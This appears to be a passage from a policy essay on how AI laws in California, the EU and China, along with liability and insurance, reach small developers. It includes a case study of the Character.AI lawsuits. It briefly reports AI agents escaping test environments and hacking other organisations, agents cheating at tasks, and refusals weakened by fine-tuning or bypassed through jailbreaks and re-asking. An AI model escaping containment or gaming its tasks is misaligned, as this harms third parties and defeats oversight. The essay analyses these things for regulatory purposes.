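A law could require every producer to carry insurance. If Millbrook had to insure against the full $40 million and victims claimed for all the harm, a premium equal to the expected claims would be $800,000 a year without the precautions and $200,000 with them. Millbrook would then save money by buying the roaster. But the insurer would have to check that Millbrook was using it. Without checks, the premium would be the same either way, and Millbrook would have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. If victims claimed for only a tenth of the harm, the saving would fall to $60,000 and Millbrook wouldn't buy the roaster. Some small companies would also close because they couldn't afford the premium.

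Insurers are least likely to check the companies that most need it. Lytton found that they mainly gave safety advice and price incentives to large farms, because a small farm's premium doesn't cover an expert's time. His full study, also called *Using Insurance to Regulate Food Safety* (2022), adds that underwriters had few past claims, so they relied on news of big outbreaks and their own impressions of a farmer's competence. Lytton suggests that small farms could pool their risks or get subsidised insurance, which might support higher premiums and more inspection. Insurers covering harm from AI would probably start with even fewer past claims.

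Holding buyers and retailers liable gives a company with money a reason to check a supplier without any. States differ on which companies in a supply chain are liable for contaminated food. Kellogg and King Nut faced claims that PCA couldn't pay, and Kellogg told Congress that it had begun requiring suppliers to look for bacteria in their plants. But a buyer can avoid the cost of checking small suppliers by dropping them, including the careful ones. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* considers extending liability to auditors, which would give them a reason not to award a "superior" rating carelessly.

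Liability also fails when the companies that could sue choose not to. Firey (2026), in *Combating Food Poisoning with Something Besides Government*, summarises Lytton's recent argument about leafy greens, which often pick up bacteria from the manure of nearby cattle. Farmers and food companies could sue the cattle owners but almost never do, partly because insurance settlements remove their incentive to pursue the source.

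An owner can still go to prison after the company goes bankrupt, so the threat of prison can deter the owner of a judgment-proof company when damages can't. But prosecutors won their case against the Parnells with evidence of faked certificates and deceived customers, and even so, more than six years passed between the recall and the sentences. Such cases are a warning to people who know their product is dangerous, but they would do much less to influence Ashby, whose managers don't know that fine-tuning has weakened their chatbot's refusals.

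### The 2011 Act and its small-producer exemption

Congress responded to this and other outbreaks with the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011. The Act shifted the FDA's work from responding to outbreaks towards preventing them. According to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, the Act's rules require food manufacturers to plan for hazards and importers to check their foreign suppliers, and they also set safety standards for growing produce and create a system for accrediting outside auditors.

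An amendment by Senators Jon Tester and Kay Hagan exempted many small farms from the full requirements if they sold more than half of their food locally and directly, for example to consumers. The exemption was lasting, whereas the meat and supplement rules had only given small firms more time. Boys, Ollinger and Geyer explain that Congress recognised how hard the new rules would be for small farms. Sustainable farming groups supported the exemption, while public health organisations and the food industry opposed it.

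The cost argument is strong because the smallest meat plants had paid several times as much per pound as the largest to comply with the 1996 rule. Farms that sell locally also tend to cause smaller outbreaks. But a customer at a farm stall can't see salmonella any better than a supermarket can, and a friendly farmer may not know it is there. The industry's opposition deserves some suspicion, since large producers gain when small competitors must bear the same fixed costs. The public health groups had no such interest, though, and Lytton's findings make their concern more serious. An exempt farm that sells at a market stall may have no large buyer to audit it and no insurer willing to visit, so possibly nobody checks it.

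There is little evidence about the Act's results. Giles, in *Refresh Your Food-Safety Focus*, reports only three multistate outbreaks from fresh produce other than sprouts in 2025, about 10% to 20% of the usual yearly number. One good year doesn't show that the Act worked, and by July 2026 an outbreak of the parasite cyclospora had Americans avoiding salads. Reported outbreaks of all kinds had also risen after 2017, when the Act was already in force. None of these figures separates exempt farms from the rest. Multistate outbreaks would also be a poor test of the exemption, because a farm that sells locally will rarely cause one.

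PCA wouldn't have qualified for the exemption, because it sold mainly to manufacturers and institutions across the country. The local-sales condition therefore matters at least as much as the size condition. A company with 2.5% of a market can contaminate thousands of products if other companies use what it makes. A two-person team that publishes a popular fine-tuned model has the same kind of reach, and a threshold based only on revenue would exempt it.

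## AI laws in California, the European Union and China: which developers they reach

California's law on advanced AI exempts most developers through thresholds for computing power and revenue. The European Union's main threshold is based only on computing power. China has no size threshold and regulates almost any chatbot that is open to the public. These choices largely determine which smaller developers are legally required to do safety work.

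### California's Senate Bill 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers only "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Duties of every frontier developer | Extra duties of large frontier developers |
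|---|---|---|
| Publication | A short report on each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions | A safety framework, and summaries of the model's risk assessments |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | Regular summaries of risks from using models inside the company |
| Honesty | No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No misleading statements about following the framework |
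| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | An anonymous internal channel for such reports |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

A smaller frontier developer that skips its report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty. But if the company punishes an employee for warning about a danger, the employee can sue.

The law requires a large developer to explain in a framework how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing and the security of its weights, and then to follow that framework. It sets no minimum level of safety. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own promises, which the Future of Life Institute's graders cannot do. But the company can weaken those promises if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped the leading labs from dropping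 their commitments to pause.

It also covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would probably not cover a chatbot that encouraged 100 users, one at a time, to harm themselves.

Ashby, the ten-person company with the furniture chatbot, is far below the computing threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/140 of the threshold. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the definition concerns computing power that the developer itself used. A company that adapts another developer's frontier model therefore appears to be exempt too, as are application builders, who train nothing.

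The revenue test can exempt a much more important company. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. Even if Z.ai trained a model above the computing threshold, its revenue would be too low for it to count as a large developer. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it would pass $500 million in 2028, and the extra duties would start in 2029. California would also struggle to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing.

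In the law's opening findings, the legislature said it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the thresholds every year, starting by January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does little to fill the gap. It also has two tiers of duties, according to Davis Polk (2026). An earlier version defined large developers by computing power, but amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that definition with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls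 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Act differs from California's law mainly by giving the state's financial regulator broad power to write and enforce rules. New York could therefore add detail to the duties without a new law.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to much smaller models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this amount of training compute as typical of a model with one billion parameters. When the guidelines came out in 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack.

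The Act places duties on the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires safety tuning or testing for dangerous abilities.

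Providers of open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary, as long as the licence is free and the weights are public. Charging for commercial use ends the exemption, PPC Land reports. The exemption saves small open-source developers some work. But firms that adapt exempt models, such as Ashby, need to know what the original developer tested, and the exemption removes the developer's duty to tell them.

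A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which triggers the Act's main safety duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can apply the same duties to an unusually capable model below the threshold. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

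The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test. A company that used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model would have to assess systemic risks for the EU but would have no duties under SB 53. The AI Act's preamble says that compliance should take account of a provider's size and allow simpler methods for small firms, but a small company above the threshold still has the same basic duties as Google.

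Few small companies will reach these thresholds, though doing so costs less than it sounds. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, while 10^26 would cost about $140 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up could still afford to train a model that the EU regulates and California does not.

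### When an adapter becomes a provider

A firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. Under the Commission's guidelines, that means the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, Slaughter and May notes, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for other models. A firm that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

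Ashby is far below the threshold, since one-third of Llama's training would be about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. If Ashby trained three times on 3,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, it would use about 2 × 10^17 operations, so it would have to do about a million times more training before the duties applied.

The rule lets firms adapt models without heavy paperwork, as the Commission wants, but it is a poor guide to safety. Cao and colleagues showed that a short round of harmless training can badly weaken a model's refusals, and removing them on purpose also takes very little computing power. The amount of training may show roughly how much a firm has added to a model's abilities, but it is almost no help in judging how much of the original safety tuning is left.

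Other parts of the AI Act regulate certain uses of AI, such as hiring, whatever model a company chooses. A chatbot that discusses late deliveries is unlikely to fall under the strictest of these rules.

### Who signed the code of practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so the little-known signatories are mostly promising to write documentation and respect copyright.

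OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the EU AI Act, and it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Mistral's case shows that signing the code can reveal little about a developer's safety practices. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years. Mistral signed the code that same month. Almost a year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no published safety framework and failed the company on risk assessment. Mistral may still have kept its word, because the code requires a framework only for models with systemic risk, and a signatory can give it to the Commission without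 publishing the whole document. Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has a good framework, a poor one or none. Meta, which refused to sign, published a fuller framework over the same period.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

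The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 million in sales, 3% would be €300,000, so the maximum would be €15 million, one and a half times its annual sales. The Commission would presumably fine a small firm much less, since penalties have to be proportionate, but the formula is harsher on small firms than on large ones.

So far the Commission has used these powers mildly, and the known cases involve leading labs. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January.

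Lawyers question whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If it does not apply, it would not cover some of the riskiest work at the largest companies. Smaller developers can learn little from either case about how likely they are to be investigated, because both incidents were exceptional and the companies had disclosed them.

### China's registration system

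China's Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly, so it covers most public chatbots. Before launch, the company assesses its own service and submits the results, with its test questions and blocked keywords, to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials run their own tests before they accept the registration. A company that builds on another firm's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure, so the rules cover companies that build applications as well as those that train models.

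The tests follow a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and Baidu were among the companies that helped draft it. The standard is formally voluntary, but it supports the registration process, so a company that ignored it would risk rejection.

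China's security standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two concern accuracy and reliability in sensitive services. Companies write their own banks of test questions for these risks and update them every month.

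| What the test measures | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers when it should | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

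The third test is a sensible addition because a model could pass the second by refusing every question. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model can't just avoid politics.

The content test also applies to the model's answers before any filter has changed them, so a company can't pass it with a keyword blocker alone. This matters to foreign developers who adapt the model, because they download it without the filters on the original developer's website.

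China doesn't give small companies the exemptions that California does, but its rules apply to services offered to the public in China, not to model files posted on Hugging Face. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought the rules for open-weight models might soon change. The think tank CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

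### Whether tests for prohibited content improve other kinds of safety

The Chinese standard barely addresses the dangers that most concern the leading labs. Its list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons or hacking by name. A company could include questions about them under national security or illegal content, but it doesn't have to. The bank of questions that a model should refuse only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, which are values and discrimination.

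The listed risk closest to self-harm is endangering someone's physical or mental health, which falls under other people's rights. The 2,000-question bank needs only 20 questions on this risk, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10. A model could answer all 10 dangerously and still score 99%, above the required 90%.

A model trained to refuse some requests might also learn to refuse others, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 offer some support for this. The model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of 10 technical tasks that involved building working attacks on software without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

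GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, The Next Web reported. That is worse than CAISI's first result, and the difference may come from wording, because a request with an obvious criminal purpose is easier to recognise than a technical job that a security researcher might also want done.

Two other Chinese models show the same weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the refusals by asking again.

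These comparisons put the Chinese models at a disadvantage in one respect, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any filters that Z.ai's service may have, but left the American companies' filters on. The results fairly reflect what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but they can't separate the effect of training from that of the filters.

The tests also can't show what the Chinese standard achieved, because nobody has compared a model before and after its developer prepared for registration. GLM-5.2 did better than other Chinese models on biology questions and appeared harder to jailbreak, although all their developers face the same national rules. The American models refused even more biology questions, though no American law required them to. A developer's own priorities therefore seem to matter more here than the official test. None of these studies covered self-harm,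 so it is still unknown whether the official test protects vulnerable users.

### The case for size thresholds

| Developer | California | EU rules for general-purpose models | China, if it offers a public service there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer above 10^26 operations, with over $500 million in revenue | All duties | All duties | Assessment and registration |
| Trainer above 10^26, with less revenue | Basic duties | All duties | Assessment and registration |
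| Trainer between 10^25 and 10^26 | None | All duties | Assessment and registration |
| Trainer between 10^23 and 10^25 | None | Basic duties, fewer if open-source | Assessment and registration |
| Typical model adapter | None | None | Assessment and registration |
| Application builder | None | None | Simpler registration if the model is already registered |

The best argument for California's approach starts with the larger share of revenue that small companies would spend on compliance. Suppose a safety framework, the tests behind it and the staff to maintain it cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 40% for one that earns $5 million. The smallest meat plants faced a milder version of this problem.

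If small companies leave the market, the remaining ones face less competition. Customers may then pay more and have fewer suppliers to switch to when one behaves badly. Large developers can also use safety rules to keep rivals out, whether or not they supported the rules for that reason.

The costs are harder to justify for small developers because their models are usually less dangerous than the leading labs' models. A model trained with a thousandth of the computing power is unlikely to be the first that can help a novice make a pathogen. Regulators also have few experts, and a month spent on a ten-person chatbot company leaves them less time for the company most likely to reach a dangerous ability first. Finally, a developer can easily estimate computing power before training starts, so it can know in advance which duties it will have.

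These are good reasons to exempt small firms from expensive tests, but weaker reasons to exempt them from every duty. Ashby couldn't afford a biological red team, but it could retest its chatbot's refusals after each round of fine-tuning. A single threshold for all duties doesn't account for this difference in cost.

### How quickly smaller developers catch up

The argument from ability also holds only for a limited time. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

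AISI measured this in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

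Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Later estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives the lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked at general ability and found on 3 December that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

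A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. In July, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Those models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 software-attack tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Even a short delay also helps defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good open model.

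But the delay helps only if they use it, and a threshold that looks safe at release may no longer look safe six months later. SB 53 covers the first company to reach a dangerous ability if it is large enough. The second company may reach the same ability with less computing power or revenue, and so have far fewer obligations under the law. If it publishes the model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, so its release could be the more dangerous of the two.

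Some developers respond to this risk even though no American law requires them to. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This copies a practice of the leading labs, though two weeks is very little time to fix vulnerable software around the world.

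For many other harms, the lag doesn't matter. A chatbot needs only fluent conversation to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, and a model with 8 billion parameters can manage that. Its danger depends on who uses it, what the developer trained it to do and whether anyone monitors it. A threshold of 10^26 training operations measures none of these things. Laws on companion chatbots apply to the product, whatever the size of the model.

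### Approval before release

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed in October 2026 that AI models should need approval before release. This would reverse the burden of proof. Under SB 53, a large developer publishes its own risk assessment and releases the model, whereas Hinton's proposal would require it to satisfy a regulator first, as the maker of a new drug must.

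The case for requiring approval is strongest for capable open-weight models, because a regulator can't effectively recall them after release. Approval would also address the problem of companies relaxing their promises when competitors do, since no company could release a model by pointing to a less careful rival.

The main objection to requiring approval is that nobody yet has a good enough test to base it on. Test results can change with the wording of a request, as GLM-5.2's did. A regulator with weak tests might approve dangerous models, giving their developers an official endorsement to show customers. It might also reject useful models, including some that defenders need.

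Approval would be hard on smaller developers too. If every model needed it, the regulator would have to examine thousands of fine-tuned copies, and a company like Ashby might wait months to correct a chatbot's spelling. Requiring it only for the largest models would exempt most smaller developers again. A threshold based on measured abilities would be better than one based on computing power, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether it needed approval. Developers could also avoid the rule by publishing in a country without one. These objections are stronger against requiring approval for every model than against requiring it only for the few open-weight models whose dangerous abilities come close to those of the leading labs' models.

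### Qualifications for engineers

A 2025 proposal by Sharma would regulate people instead of models by requiring AI engineers to have a government licence to practise. Doctors already need one, and so do engineers who approve bridge designs in many countries.

Such a rule could reach small firms that no computing threshold covers. Ashby's main problem is that nobody there knows fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a qualified engineer would know to check for this. An engineer who could lose the right to work would also have a personal reason to refuse to release an unsafe product. The engineer could still lose that right if the company went bankrupt, so the rule might influence a firm that has little to fear from damages because it couldn't pay them.

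It is hard to decide who should need permission to fine-tune a model. Building a bridge requires land, materials and a permit, so an unqualified designer is easy to catch, but fine-tuning a model takes only an afternoon on a rented computer. A rule covering everyone who does it would include students and hobbyists, while a narrower rule would miss many of the people who publish altered models. People who deliberately remove a model's refusals often use false names and wouldn't apply for permission.

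The knowledge also changes quickly. An engineer who passed an examination in 2023 would have learned little about agents that cheat at their tasks, so the qualification would need frequent renewal. Qualified people would probably be expensive at first, and the leading labs could outbid small firms for them. Lawmakers could reduce these costs by requiring one qualified person, rather than every programmer, to approve a product before release, and by limiting the rule to products for children, patients and other vulnerable users. A small firm could then hire an outside engineer for a few days, much as a small builder hires a structural engineer. This arrangement would carry the same risk as PCA's audits if the engineer depended on the firm's approval for the next job.

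## Companion chatbots: lawsuits and insurance

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play rather than for help with a task. Character.AI, one of the best known, lets users talk to characters created mostly by other users. In 2025 it had about 20 million monthly users, about 70 employees and projected revenue of $50 million a year, according to AI News' *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. Its projected revenue was a tenth of the $500 million at which California's law on advanced AI counts a developer as large. Lawsuits, state attorneys general and newer laws on companion chatbots have put far more pressure on the company than laws based on computing power.

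### The complaint against Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November and founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders. This history comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an early ruling in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true.

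People who leave a leading lab can apparently bring its safety practices with them, as at Thinking Machines Lab. But the complaint against Character.AI alleges that its founders set up the company partly to get around Google's safety rules.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of them. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 Sewell died by suicide, moments after exchanging affectionate messages with that character.

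His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case.

| Claim | What Garcia argued | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Defects in the app's design caused the death | Could proceed |
| Negligence | The defendants created a foreseeable risk and didn't reduce it | Could proceed |
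| Failure to warn | She would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger | Could proceed |
| Breach of a Florida child-protection law | Characters simulated sexual activity with a child under 16 | Could proceed |
| Deceptive practices | Characters insisted they were real people, and some posed as therapists | Could proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants unfairly kept Sewell's fees and personal data | Could proceed |
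| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

The last claim failed partly because the conduct affected Sewell rather than his mother, who wasn't present.

### Why it matters whether a chatbot is a product

To win a negligence claim, a family has to prove that the company was careless. That is difficult in a new industry with no agreed standard for what a careful company would do. Under strict product liability, the family has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Character.AI tried to avoid this claim by arguing that software isn't a tangible good.

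Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Conway therefore separated the app's design from what its characters said, and allowed the product claims only to the extent that they concerned the design. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering.

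This standard is fairly practical for a small developer, since adding a reporting button or stopping a character from claiming to be human costs much less than training a new model. But design is hard to separate from speech, because a character's affectionate manner is arguably both.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot's characters to video game characters without explaining why a language model's words express anything. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports that the company asked in June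 2025 for permission to appeal immediately.

Google and Character.AI agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle the case before a jury heard it. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle cases in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

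Other developers therefore know that such a case can survive an early challenge, but not what losing one would cost. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so another judge could disagree. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

### Why Garcia sued Google too

Google had far more money than Character.AI, just as Kellogg had more than the Peanut Corporation of America. But Garcia still needed a legal reason to hold Google responsible for another company's app, and she gave two.

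One of Garcia's arguments against Google was that it had supplied a component of the app. A component maker can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component is defective. It can also be liable for a sound component if it takes a substantial part in building it into the product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the model and provided computing services without which the app couldn't have existed.

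Conway said it wouldn't have been enough to show that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. She cited a Florida case in which patients couldn't treat a brand-name drug's label as a "component" of the generic that copied it. By that reasoning, a developer that publishes research is unlikely to be held liable for what others build with it. Her ruling doesn't settle whether publishing a model's weights is more like publishing research or supplying a part.

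Garcia also argued that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI. Google's employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, and the company had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs. Conway contrasted such tailoring with services that a company offers to everyone on the same terms. A supplier that sells thousands of small developers the same access to a model would probably be harder to sue on these grounds than Google was. If courts took that view, suppliers would have little reason to check what their smallest customers build.

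### Character.AI's changes and their timing

| Date | Lawsuits, inquiries and laws | Character.AI's changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Garcia hasn't yet sued | The app no longer has a rating for ages 12 and over |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Messages direct users who mention self-harm to a helpline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and the state opens an investigation | The company announces a separate model for teenagers |
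| August and September 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies; the Federal Trade Commission questions seven of them; more families sue | No major change |
| October 2025 | California enacts its companion chatbot law | The company announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | New York's companion law takes effect | The under-18 limit takes effect |
| 2026 | California's law takes effect, the families agree to settle and Kentucky sues, all in January | The company announces more help for users who mention self-harm, and closer monitoring |

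Several changes came within days or weeks of legal action, and the company referred to news reports and regulators' questions when it announced the under-18 limit. Both suggest that outside pressure mattered. But so many lawsuits, inquiries and laws came in the autumn of 2025 that it's impossible to separate their effects by date. California's law can't fully explain the limit, because it doesn't require companies to stop children from chatting.

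The age rating changed after Sewell's death but before Garcia sued. The company may have acted because it expected a lawsuit, or for other reasons. It was losing money on computing, so losing some young users may have cost it less than it appeared. About 2.1 million of its 21.6 million US accounts, or 10%, belonged to people who gave an age under 18. The true share was probably higher, since children can lie about their age.

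The limit also has gaps. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office says in its complaint that under-18s could still use Stories, a feature in which they set up romantic scenes between characters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states say in their court filing that the limit applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors. The limit is also voluntary, so a new owner could remove it.

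### Bankruptcy and the new owner

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, only partly because of lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites company figures showing that Character Technologies spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company itself thought the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't prove to other developers that a lawsuit will destroy an unsafe company.

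Character.AI had stopped developing its own models and begun adapting open-weight ones to save money. Like Ashby, the company with the furniture chatbot, it now risked weakening a model's refusals by training it further. This risk is more serious for a companion app than for a furniture chatbot, because people talk to companions about sex, loneliness and self-harm every day.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Together, the bids equal about 2% of what Google agreed to pay in 2024. Anyone with a claim against Character.ai has to share its remaining assets with its other creditors, so future victims may be unable to collect damages even if they win in court.

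The bankruptcy also tests whether safety practices last under a new owner. In October, 40 attorneys general told the court they wanted any buyer to, among other things, check ages without relying on a stated birthday, limit minors' open-ended chats, and prevent characters from posing as doctors or therapists. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract left out all nine of their conditions. In late November, 42 attorneys general challenged the sale of users' private chats. In *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's Office objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the existing privacy policies.

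On 2 December Character.AI said that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to the buyer, and that the buyer was committed to its safety standards. The states appear to have won a privacy concession, but a stated commitment is easier to abandon than a court order. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

### Whether other companion apps followed

When Character.AI announced its limit, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, hoped other companies would follow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The clearest later example was Meta, a much larger company, which said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Meta was facing lawsuits and inquiries of its own, so it may not have been copying Character.AI.

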